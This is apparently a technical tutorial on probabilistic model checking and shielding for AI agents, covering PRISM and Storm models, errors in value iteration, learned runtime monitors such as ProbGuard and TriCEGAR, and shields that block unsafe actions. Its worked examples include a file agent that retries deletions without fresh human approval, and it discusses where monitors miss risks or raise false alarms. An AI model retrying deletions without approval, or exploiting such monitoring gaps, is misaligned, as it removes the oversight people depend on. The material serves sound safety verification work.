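Commands in different modules that share an action name run in the same step. For example, whenever the agent waits, the human module's [wait] command randomly determines whether an approval arrives.

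The state has to contain every fact that the formula uses or that affects what can happen next. The fresh-approval rule uses ok and del. It doesn't use err, but the model needs err to restrict retries to failed deletions. Three Booleans allow eight combinations, and the agent can reach four of them. Each further Boolean can double the number of states, so modellers leave out what they can.

One step in this model is one action by the agent, and the value of p depends on what counts as a step. If the modeller splits each waiting step into two, p has to fall from 0.1 to 1 − √0.9, or about 0.051, to keep approvals equally frequent, and a deadline of k waiting steps becomes 2k steps.

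In this model, approvals and errors happen by chance, and the agent chooses only after an error, when it can [wait] or [retry]. Its probability of keeping the fresh-approval rule forever is therefore 0 if it always retries and 1 if it never does. If the agent retried after 30% of the errors in its logs, the modeller can treat this choice as random too. Each approved deletion then leads to an unapproved retry with probability 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. This estimate is more informative than a range from 0 to 1, but it holds only while the agent keeps retrying at the same rate.

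The labels at the end are the atomic propositions that formulas can use. Their definitions need as much care as the formula. If the modeller defined "del" as `del & !err`, failed attempts would not be labelled "del" in the trace. A failed deletion followed by an unapproved retry would then look like a single deletion and satisfy the rule.

A deadlock is a state in which no command can run. Suppose the modeller removes both [retry] commands and changes the agent's guard for waiting to `!ok & !err`. The model then deadlocks after a failed deletion. By default, PRISM repairs a deadlock by adding a loop from that state to itself. Here the loop repeats a state labelled del, so the rule fails because of deletions that never happened. If a run is supposed to end, the modeller should add a final state with no event labels and put the loop there.

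### Merging states

Real agents have too many states to list, so every model merges some of them. Suppose an agent deletes one folder per task. Of these folders, 90% have a backup and 10% do not. Deleting a folder without a backup loses important data with probability 0.2, and deleting one with a backup never does. The requirement is that whenever the agent is ready to delete, the risk of loss is at most 0.05:

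P≥1[G(ready → P≤0.05[F loss])]

The full model has two ready states, one for each kind of folder. A modeller who leaves out the backup can merge these states either by averaging the probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or by keeping both sets of probabilities and letting a scheduler choose between them.

| Model | Risk for the whole task | Risk when ready to delete |
|---|---|---|
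| Full | 0.02 | 0 or 0.2 |
| Merged by averaging | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Merged with a choice | between 0 and 0.2 | between 0 and 0.2 |

The averaged model meets the requirement, although the full model violates it for every folder without a backup. The model with a choice correctly fails the requirement.

Merging with a choice is sound because some scheduler of the merged model can reproduce anything the full model does. The merged model's Pmin and Pmax therefore enclose the true probability, and if both are on the same side of a bound, the verdict also holds for the full model. The drawback is false alarms, where the merged model violates a property that the full model satisfies. For example, P≤0.05[F loss] is true for the whole task, but the merged model has a Pmax of 0.2 because a scheduler can treat every folder as one without a backup.

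*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) handles false alarms by starting with a coarse model and splitting merged states only where necessary. When the coarse model violates a bound, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a small MDP. The method then tests whether the full model can behave the same way. In the folder example it can't, because only 10% of folders lack a backup. Splitting the ready state then gives the correct risk of 0.02.

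Averaging also gave the right risk for the whole task, but only for this mix of folders. If half of them lacked backups, the true risk would be 0.1, while the averaged model would still give 0.02. The range from 0 to 0.2 would remain valid.

### Missing history

In a Markov model, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. If the state leaves out a relevant fact about the past, those probabilities can be badly wrong.

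Suppose an agent has to delete 1,000 files and tries each one up to three times. It deletes 980 at the first attempt, but the other 20 are locked and fail every time. The log contains 1,040 attempts, 60 of which failed. A model with a single "attempt" state therefore gives each attempt a failure probability of 60/1,040, or 5.8%. Cubing this gives a chance of about 1 in 5,200 that a file fails all three attempts, when the true figure is 1 in 50. The error disappears if the state also records whether the previous attempt on the same file failed, because first attempts then fail with probability 0.02 and repeated attempts with probability 1.

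A history variable can also be too coarse. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) discusses a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Its model records whether the time limit has passed but not how long the agent has been away, so it gives the same risk after one minute as after nine.

For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use a countdown instead. A deadline of 100 steps needs a monitor with 103 states: 101 for the countdown, one for when no deadline is running and one for a violation. As defined in the paper, this monitor accepts a response one step late, because it reports a violation only if there is still no response on the step after the countdown reaches zero. With a step of a tenth of a second, the delay hardly matters for a 100-step deadline, but it matters more for their rule that requires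 an emergency stop within two steps.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a test for whether the next state depends on more than the current one. It fits one chain whose probabilities depend on the current state and another whose probabilities depend on the last two, then compares them using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. On 15 artificial data sets in which the last two states mattered, the test detected this every time, while a simpler check that compares how long successful runs take never did. The experiments used only simulated runs, so they don't show whether real agents' runs pass. The test can also miss the influence of events many steps earlier.

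### Estimating the probabilities

The modeller can estimate an unknown probability by counting. In one of ProbGuard's household models, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases it turned the stove on next. The estimate is 31/184, or about 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 23%.

Interval Markov chains and interval MDPs, which PRISM supports, use such ranges in place of single numbers. Uncertainty about one step can grow much larger over a run. Suppose the file agent made 4 errors in 200 logged deletions. The estimated error rate is 2%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 5%, so the probability of at least one error in ten deletions is between about 5% and 40%.

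A model with many estimates needs a wider confidence interval for each, so that all the intervals are likely to contain their true values at once. With 20 estimates, 99.75% intervals give an overall confidence of at least 95%.

The modeller also has to decide how to treat transitions that never appear in the log. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns an MDP from an agent's tool calls and treats unseen transitions as impossible. This helps detect unusual runs, but it gives every accident that hasn't happened yet a probability of zero. For household agents, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add 1 to the count of every transition that makes physical sense. If 200 deletions produced no errors, this would give an error probability of 1/202. Neither method gives an upper bound on the risk.

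### How many clean runs are enough?

An upper bound can come from a number of test runs without a violation. If the true probability of a violation per run were 0.01, the chance of seeing n clean runs would be 0.99ⁿ. This is at most 0.05 when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So 299 clean runs support a bound of 0.01 with 95% confidence. A smaller bound p requires about 3/p clean runs, or about three million for a bound of one in a million. If one run contains a violation, the 0.01 bound requires 473 runs.

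The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability of a violation. The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, running 30 tasks ten times each gives only 30 independent observations, not 300, and the bound is 0.095 instead of 0.01.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves more generally that if runs share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty, a streak of successes is at least as likely as it would be with independent runs. A clean record is then weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

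Assuming independence can also make the probabilities inside a model wrong. Suppose private data leaks only if two filters both fail, and each fails 5% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.25% chance of a leak, but if the filters fail on the same inputs, the true chance is 5%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a policy, and these bounds hold however such failures are correlated.

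### Text generation and game-playing

For five tokens after "The player won because", the text-generation chain built by Gross and colleagues had 11 states for the small model BERT and about 260,000 for Mistral-7B. Mistral's probability of generating male-biased text was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female-biased text. Building and checking the chain for the male-bias result took about 13 hours.

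These probabilities are only lower bounds. At each step the tool kept tokens until they covered 80% of the probability or until it had 15 tokens. As a result, 67% or more of the total probability could end up in the dead end, and an upper bound would have to count all of that as biased. In a two-token test with another model, Gemma-2B, lowering the limit from 32,000 tokens to nine reduced the chain from 9,637 states to 499 and the result from 0.005 to 0.004.

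The same team also used language models as schedulers in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). They start with a PRISM model of a game, an MDP whose probabilities are known. For each state the agent can reach, their tool describes the state in a prompt to the language model and reads an action from the answer. This turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which Storm then checks.

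In one game, the agent has to cross a 4×4 grid of slippery ice without falling through a hole. Four of the five small open models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional reinforcement learning policy. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but its Markov chain had only four states, too few to reach the goal, because the shortest route passes through seven squares. The numbers of states and transitions match those of an agent that answers "up" every time and slides along the top row forever.

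The largest chain the tool completed for a language model had 691 states. It came from a stock-trading game, in which Llama 3.2 went bankrupt with probability 0.15.

These results assume that the language model sees only the current state and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Fixing the random seed ensured the second condition. A different seed could produce a different policy, and an agent that remembers its earlier moves would need a larger Markov model.

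### Learning a model from an agent's behaviour

Most agents don't work in a game with known probabilities, so *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a system that learns an MDP while the agent runs and repeatedly checks it with Storm. Developers define the states by hand. For a program-repair agent with 14 tools, these are stages such as collecting information and trying to fix the bug. The paper presents a proof of concept without measured results.

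TriCEGAR, its successor, learns the states from logs with a decision tree. The tree separates situations by which tool the agent uses next, so it may merge two situations that lead to the same tool but carry different risks. Koohestani and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 simulated runs of file operations and 1,000 runs with added anomalies. It detected unusual run lengths and unusual mixes of reading and writing, but the check for unusual mixes also produced many false alarms. The researchers suspect that some merged states are too broad, and they have not yet built the step that would split them.

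Both systems treat the agent's choice of tool as nondeterministic, which makes their results easy to misread. AgentGuard predicts whether the agent will fix a bug using Pmax for success, which is the probability of success with the best possible choice of tools. TriCEGAR suggests a warning when Pmin for failure exceeds a threshold, which happens only if failure is likely even with the best choices. A cautious monitor would use Pmax for failure, or a Markov chain that includes the agent's observed choices.

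ProbGuard, first released as *Pro2Guard* (2025), uses a Markov chain. Its states are combinations of yes-or-no facts, and the timing tests used models with up to 32 states. As the agent runs, the system looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this is below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on a household agent driven by GPT-4o-mini:

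| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent below 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs, but it also kept the agent from completing most tasks. Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness.

In driving simulations, ProbGuard warned before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned up to 15.84 seconds in advance and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The longest advance warning, 38.66 seconds, came with a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run.

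Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. To be 95% confident that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one, they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household agent. The lower driving figure depends on treating unseen transitions as impossible. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only estimation errors, not errors caused by facts missing from the state.

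### When the agent or its environment changes

A learned model describes the agent and environment that produced the data. ProbGuard collects its runs before deployment and doesn't update the chain afterwards. The agent receives no warnings during data collection, so ProbGuard's warnings can make the chain less accurate by changing how the agent behaves.

AgentGuard keeps learning, but old data can hide a recent change. Suppose the file agent made 20 errors in 1,000 deletions before an update, and 10 errors in the next 100. The combined estimate is 30/1,100, or 2.7%. The new data alone give 10%, but with a wide confidence interval of about 5% to 18%.

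A small change in an agent's per-step probabilities can have a large effect on a whole run. Suppose an agent finishes its task with probability 0.09 at each step, fails permanently with probability 0.01, and otherwise continues. It eventually succeeds with probability 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. If an update raises the failure probability to 0.02 per step, the chance of eventual success falls to 0.09/0.11, or about 0.82. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* extends this calculation to larger chains and recommends using it to decide which changes need new tests.

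After an update to the agent, the count of 299 clean runs has to start again. But if an MDP leaves the agent's choices open and every scheduler meets a bound, the updated agent will also meet it, provided that it has no new actions and the environment still behaves as modelled. If the update adds a tool, the modeller has to add the new actions and check the bound again.

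## What does a probabilistic model checker compute, and when is it wrong?

A probabilistic model checker can return a wrong number even when the model and the formula are right. Most checkers approximate the answer by repeated calculation, and the usual rule for when to stop does not bound the remaining error.

### Graph search, then arithmetic

To answer a reachability query, the checker computes the probability of reaching a set of target states. It first finds the states where this probability is exactly 0 or 1. In a Markov chain, the backward search that CTL checkers use for EF finds every state with a path to the target. All other states have probability 0. A state has probability 1 if no path leads from it to a probability-0 state without passing through the target. In an MDP, the search also has to account for the available actions. The search depends only on which steps are possible,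 not on their probabilities, so it makes no rounding errors.

For the agent that can ask, act or wait, graph search answers three of the four earlier queries, and only the maximum probability of harm needs arithmetic. Let x be that probability in the start state. Asking gives 0.5x, acting gives 0.1 and waiting gives x. There are three common ways to find x:

- Value iteration starts with x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with the highest value that any action gives. Here x becomes 0.1 after one round and stays there.
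- Linear programming looks for the smallest x that satisfies x ≥ 0.5x, x ≥ 0.1 and x ≥ x, which is again 0.1. With many states, it minimises the sum of their values.
- Policy iteration starts with some scheduler, computes its probabilities and switches to a better action wherever one exists. "Always ask" gives x = 0, so it switches to "act", which gives 0.1. No action improves on that, so it stops.

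Linear programming is the only one of the three with a known polynomial-time algorithm. Value iteration is still usually the default, and it was the fastest overall in the experiments in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues).

### From LTL to reachability

As in ordinary model checking, the checker converts an LTL formula into an automaton that runs in step with the model. The two together form a new model, called the product, in which each state pairs a model state with an automaton state. For the fresh-approval rule, the automaton is the locked/unlocked monitor with a third state for a violation. The probability of breaking the rule is the probability of reaching a product state in which the automaton is in its violation state.

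A formula such as GF reset needs another step, because it requires infinitely many visits to reset states. The checker finds end components, which are sets of states where a scheduler can keep the run forever while still being able to get from any state in the set to any other. In a finite MDP, every run eventually stays in an end component with probability 1. If that component contains a reset state, the scheduler can keep returning to it. So the maximum probability of GF reset is the maximum probability of reaching an end component that contains a reset state, which the checker can compute as a reachability query.

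The automaton can become very large. It must be at least partly deterministic, because an automaton that guesses how a run will continue could give wrong probabilities when later steps are random. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from about ten years earlier. PRISM translated one fairness condition into an automaton with 4 states, but joining two such conditions with "and" produced over 10,000 states, and the translation of three did not finish within a week. Newer translators have largely removed this obstacle. The worst-case running time is still doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), but only polynomial in the size of the MDP.

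### A wrong answer after one round

Suppose an agent is waiting for a long job. At each step, the job succeeds with probability 0.0001, fails with probability 0.0001 and otherwise continues. Success and failure are equally likely, so the job eventually fails with probability 0.5. The requirement P≤0.1[F failure] is therefore false.

Graph search doesn't settle the query, so the checker uses value iteration. It starts with x = 0 and applies

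x ← 0.0001 + 0.9998x.

After one round, x is 0.0001. If the checker stops as soon as x changes by less than 0.001, it stops here and reports that the failure probability is 0.0001 and the requirement is met.

The error can be large even when the latest change is small. Each change is 0.9998 times the one before, so the remaining changes add up to about 5,000 times the latest one.

PRISM's default rule is stricter. *Solution methods and options* says that PRISM stops when the relative change is below 10⁻⁶ and reports an error if it hasn't stopped within 10,000 rounds. Plain value iteration would need about 26,500 rounds here, so the user would get an error message instead of a wrong number. A user who raised the limit would get 0.4975, which is close enough for most purposes, but its relative error is 0.5%, about 5,000 times the threshold.

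Value iteration starts from 0 and approaches the true probability from below, so stopping early underestimates it. This is unsafe for an upper bound on failure, such as P≤0.1[F failure], because failure looks less likely than it is. Rewriting the requirement as P≥0.9[G(not failure)] doesn't help, because the two formulas are equivalent. For a lower bound on success, such as P≥0.9[F done], the error is conservative, because the checker underestimates the probability of success.

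### Bounds from both sides

For years, nobody knew a correct stopping rule even for reachability. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the tools' approach as a best effort without guarantees. In 2014, Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration, which runs a second calculation that starts from 1 and approaches the true value from above. The true value always lies between the two results, so the checker can stop when they are close enough.

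For the waiting agent, the interval after one round is 0.0001 to 0.9999, which shows that the calculation has barely begun. Narrowing it to a width of 0.001 takes about 34,500 rounds. Rejecting the bound of 0.1 takes only 1,116 rounds, because by then the lower end of the interval is above 0.1.

End components can prevent the upper value from falling. In the ask, act or wait model, the upper value for harm starts at 1. Waiting leads back to the same state, so its value always equals the state's current upper value, and the maximum stays at 1. The checker therefore has to merge each end component into a single state and remove the actions that never leave it. Without "wait", the upper value falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.1, where it meets the lower value.

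Two later methods are designed to reach a reliable answer sooner. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. For the waiting agent, a run is decided in one step with probability 0.0002, and half of that is failure. The undecided runs are all back in the same state, so they must split the same way. The method therefore gives exactly 0.5 after one round, although models with many undecided states take longer.

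*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) presents an algorithm that runs ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged, then guesses a slightly higher value and tests whether that guess is an upper bound. The guess is an upper bound if another round doesn't raise it for any state. Suppose the checker stops at 0.0001 and guesses 0.0011. The next round raises the guess to 0.0001 + 0.9998 × 0.0011, or about 0.0012, so the checker has to continue with a smaller convergence threshold. A guess of 0.6 would fall to 0.59998 and pass the test.

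All of these methods normally use floating-point numbers, which store only about 16 significant digits, so rounding can still cause errors. Exact arithmetic stores every number as a fraction and avoids this, but it is much slower.

### How often are the results wrong?

Hartmanns and colleagues ran the algorithms in two tools, Storm and mcsta, on 80 benchmark problems. They counted a result as wrong if it differed from a reference value by more than 0.1%, although they had set the thresholds to 10⁻⁶.

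| Method | Wrong in Storm | Wrong in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |

The guaranteed methods did worse than plain value iteration in mcsta in two cases. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute this at least partly to bugs in the code that merges end components, which a proof of the algorithm's correctness does not rule out. The error counts may be slightly low because only 71 of the problems had a reference value. But the researchers left out easy problems and deliberately included difficult structures, so everyday models probably produce fewer errors.

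Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory, but their usual implementations are not. Every floating-point method in the study failed on one family of MDPs. The agent starts between two chains of n states, one leading to a good end and the other to a bad end. A "move" takes it one step further along its chain or back to the start, each with probability 0.5. A "jump" takes it straight to one of the two ends, each with probability 0.5. The best strategy is to jump only just before the bad end and move everywhere else, which reaches the good end with probability 2/3. But for large n, the agent gets that far so rarely that the advantage of moving is lost in the approximation. With n = 20, plain value iteration returned 0.5. Policy iteration failed for n above 20, and the linear programming solvers failed above thresholds that ranged from 18 to 34. If the good end were a harmful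 outcome instead, a checker that returned 0.5 would wrongly report that the probability of harm stays within a limit of 0.6.

Hartmanns and colleagues also prove that the result of policy iteration can be off by more than ε even when it evaluates each scheduler to within ε, because a small evaluation error can make it miss a better action.

Exact methods avoid these failures but solve fewer problems. An exact variant of value iteration finished only 25 of the 80 within the 15-minute limit, while exact policy iteration finished 50 once the researchers had it solve each model in parts. They found no single best algorithm and suggest trying several when a model is slow to solve.

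### PRISM and Storm compared

*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names PRISM and Storm as the two main model checkers for these models. Both accept the PRISM language, so a user can often check the same file in both.

| | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs | PEPA (process models), SBML (biochemical models), explicit lists of states | JANI (an exchange format), Petri nets, fault trees, explicit lists of states |
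| Engines | Explicit, decision diagrams, hybrid | The same, plus one that explores only part of the model |
| Default for MDPs | Value iteration | Value iteration |
| Default precision | 10⁻⁶, relative change | 10⁻⁶ |
| Methods with error bounds | Interval iteration | Interval, sound and optimistic value iteration |
| Exact arithmetic | For some queries | For some queries |

In both PRISM and Storm, the default precision is a stopping threshold, not a guaranteed bound on the error. A user who needs a guarantee has to choose another method, for example with `-intervaliter` in PRISM or `--exact` in Storm. Storm's *Troubleshooting* suggests `--precision 1e-6` for numerical problems, but that is already the default.

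On an easy model, the choice of solution method hardly affects the answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses three methods to compute the highest probability of winning a children's board game. The answers were all about 0.63136 and differed by less than a millionth. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds, optimistic value iteration 0.018 and policy iteration 0.24. When the precision was loosened to 0.1, the answer fell to 0.58.

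The QComp competitions compare such tools. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, describes the 2020 competition, which had separate tracks for different levels of guarantee. Storm entered every track and was the only tool in the one for exact results. PRISM entered the track that required a guaranteed relative error of at most 10⁻⁶, but not the exact one. The 2023 competition used more advanced problems, so it doesn't show whether Storm or PRISM is now faster on ordinary reachability queries. Storm was the fastest on 19 of 20 models in the 2023 test of long-run averages, but that test compared it with PET and with MultiGain, an extension of PRISM, and not with PRISM itself.

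### Models that don't fit in memory

Each yes-or-no variable added to a model can double its number of states, so thirty of them allow about a billion. This growth, called state explosion, severely limits probabilistic checkers because most of their techniques need the whole model in memory, as Storm's developers point out.

A decision diagram saves memory by storing repeated structure once. The board game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, but Volk and colleagues stored its transitions in a diagram with 946 nodes. Decision diagrams work well for regular models but poorly for irregular ones. Another technique, bisimulation minimisation, merges states that behave identically, so unlike the merging in the previous section, it doesn't change the answer. It removed 95% of the game's states, but on almost all of the 80 benchmarks, finding the identical states took more time than the smaller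 model saved.

### Simulating runs instead

Statistical model checking avoids storing the model. It simulates random runs and counts how many satisfy the formula. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of runs for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, simulation takes 18,445 runs, whatever the size of the model. Just 100 runs would expose the wrong answer for the waiting agent, because about half would end in failure, although each would take 5,000 steps on average.

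At 95% confidence, the guarantee allows up to one result in twenty to miss the true value by more than ε. Hartmanns (2021), in *Competing with Probabilities*, notes that a competition that disqualified tools for a single wrong result would exclude every statistical checker. It would also exclude floating-point implementations, leaving only the exact engines of Storm and PRISM.

Rare events require far more runs. Budde and colleagues give the example of estimating a probability of about 10⁻⁹ to within 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence, which would take roughly 380 billion runs of ordinary simulation. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it makes the rare event more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards, but it requires a suitable way to change the probabilities.

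Free choice is a more basic problem, because a simulator can't run an MDP until something selects the actions. Picking them at random tests only one scheduler. In the ask, act or wait model, an agent that chooses each action with probability 1/3 causes harm with probability 0.067. A simulation would therefore suggest that P≤0.08[F harm] is true, but it is false, because an agent that acts immediately causes harm with probability 0.1. Simulating more runs would only make the 0.067 estimate more precise.

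A tool can sample many schedulers and keep the worst one it finds. This may reveal a violation, but it can't show that no worse scheduler exists. Even a model with 20 states and two actions in each has over a million memoryless schedulers. This problem doesn't arise if the agent's policy is fixed and the environment makes no free choices.

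## How does a specification become a shield for a learning agent?

A shield sits between an agent and its environment and blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. A model checker can find a scheduler that breaks a rule, but it can't stop the agent from following that scheduler. Shields are especially useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring higher numerical rewards. A penalty for accidents teaches such an agent to avoid them only after it has had some.

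Researchers first proposed shields in 2015 for ordinary reactive programs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) adapted the idea to learning agents.

### From formula to winning region

Suppose the file agent no longer deletes files directly. Instead it submits a deletion job, which runs one step later whatever the agent does in the meantime. A program can build a shield for the fresh-approval rule in four steps:

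1. Turn the formula into an automaton. Here this is the locked/unlocked monitor with a third state for a violation.
2. Write an abstract model of what can follow each action. For this rule, the model only has to record whether a job is waiting and that the human may or may not approve at any step.
3. Combine the two into a game. Each game state pairs a monitor condition with the state of the job queue. The agent chooses "submit" or "wait", then the human approves or doesn't. The agent loses if the monitor reaches a violation.
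4. Solve the game. The program marks the violation states as dangerous. It then keeps adding states in which, whatever the agent does, the human has a move that leads to a dangerous state. When it finds no more, the remaining states form the winning region.

The shield allows an action if every state that could follow lies in the winning region.

| Monitor | Job waiting | In winning region | "submit" | "wait" |
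|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked | no | yes | blocked | allowed |
| unlocked | no | yes | allowed | allowed |
| unlocked | yes | yes | blocked | allowed |
| locked | yes | no | – | – |

A locked monitor with a job waiting is dangerous because the human may not approve in time, and the agent can't cancel the job. The shield therefore blocks "submit" while the monitor is locked, even though submitting doesn't itself break the rule. It also blocks a second submission while the first job is waiting, because the first deletion will use up the approval.

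In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield looks ahead in the same way to manage the water level in a tank. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve adds one to two litres per second, and users draw up to one litre per second. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow could take it from 94 to 100. The game has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second.

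Solving such a game takes time proportional to its size (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*). If the starting state is dangerous, the rule is unrealizable in that model, so no shield exists.

The shield also interferes as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstract model could then force a violation of the rule, whatever the agent did afterwards.

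### Filtering or correcting

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, and several common algorithms have versions that can.

A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe action. It works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training. But when the shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which of the two actions gets the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. With either choice, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the replacement.

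The agent should also be able to observe the shield's state. If the file agent can't tell whether the monitor is locked, its submissions will succeed or fail for no reason it can see, which makes learning harder.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a robot in a grid, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four and learned faster in most.

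### Thresholds for risk

The game treats the environment as an opponent, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a likely one. If every action carries some risk, no shield of this kind exists. A probabilistic shield uses an MDP as its model and allows actions with small risks.

With an absolute threshold ε, the shield allows an action if the agent, acting as safely as possible afterwards, would have a probability of at most ε of reaching an unsafe state within h steps. The limit of h steps is often necessary, as with other probability bounds on endless runs.

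A relative threshold compares an action with the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the lowest risk in that state. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

Here is an absolute threshold of 0.05 applied to the agent that can ask, act or wait:

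| Action | Lowest possible risk of harm afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ask | 0 | allowed |
| act | 0.1 | blocked |
| wait | 0 | allowed |

A relative threshold with any δ above 0 also blocks "act", because the safest action has no risk and any multiple of zero is zero. The two kinds of threshold differ when every action is risky. If the safest action had a risk of 0.06, the absolute threshold would block everything, and the designer would need a fallback such as braking or taking the safest action. A relative threshold with δ = 0.5 would allow actions with risks up to 0.12, including "act".

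Könighofer and colleagues' review uses a package-delivery drone to demonstrate both an absolute guarantee and a probabilistic one. In the first experiment, the drone shared its space with a second drone, modeled as actively trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned its task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. In the second experiment, wind in each cell blew the drone off course with probability 0.05. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. The zero-risk shield sent the drone on a long detour around a building and reduced its final reward. With either of the other two shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield.

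Könighofer and colleagues also list drawbacks. A shield can slow learning by keeping the agent away from states it could learn from. Realistic models may be too large to solve, although some methods handle billions of states. A shield also depends on its model and on the agent's sensors. It can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that the vision system recognises an obstacle.

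### Safe and idle

In the ask, act or wait model, the shield allows "wait" at every step, so an agent can stay safe by waiting forever and never finish its task.

Lowering the threshold would not help, because a shield blocks an action based on what it could lead to within a finite time. F done is a liveness property, so one more "wait" never violates it.

A shield can still prevent the agent from making the goal unreachable, for example by stopping a drone from draining its battery before it arrives. Whether the agent then pursues the goal depends on its reward or on how it explores. Könighofer and colleagues mention agents that choose a random action with a small probability. An agent that would otherwise wait, but picks randomly between "ask" and "wait" in 10% of its steps, has a 0.025 probability of finishing at each step and takes 40 steps on average.

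A deadline turns the goal into a safety property. Suppose the shield has already removed "act", and a second rule gives the agent ten steps to finish, with a failure threshold of 0.05. The agent may wait five times. Asking in all five remaining steps would fail with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, but another wait would leave only four steps and a failure probability of about 0.06, so the shield blocks "wait". If the first request fails, even asking exceeds the threshold, and the shield falls back on the safest action, which is to ask again.

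The two rules have to stay separate. If harm and lateness counted as the same unsafe event and "act" were available, "act" would be the safest action in the last step, with a risk of 0.1 compared with 0.5 for asking. The fallback would then force the agent to take the action that the first shield blocks.

### Can the agent learn the formula instead?

Another approach is to make the formula itself the objective, so that the agent learns to satisfy it with the highest possible probability. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that for most formulas this approach can't offer the usual guarantee of how many samples an algorithm needs, given the size of the environment, to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability.

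The proof uses pairs of environments like these, in which an agent can press either of two buttons any number of times. In the first environment, each press of the left button leads to a goal with probability p, each press of the right button leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. With probability 1, an agent that keeps pressing the same button eventually reaches the goal if the button is the correct one and the trap if it is the wrong one.

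To tell the environments apart, the agent has to see at least one press succeed. If p is one in a billion, a million presses have only a 0.1% chance of producing a success, and without one the agent would have to guess. Whatever number of samples an algorithm uses, p can be too small for that number to be enough. The result also covers safety properties, because "never reach the trap" is just as hard to learn as "eventually reach the goal".

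Such a guarantee is possible only for formulas that are always decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "done within ten steps". Yang and colleagues show that for other formulas, the designer has to add knowledge about the environment, relax the objective or accept a weaker guarantee, though they don't claim that learning always fails in practice. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.01, for example, the earlier calculation for clean runs applies, and 299 presses are enough.

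### Small risks add up

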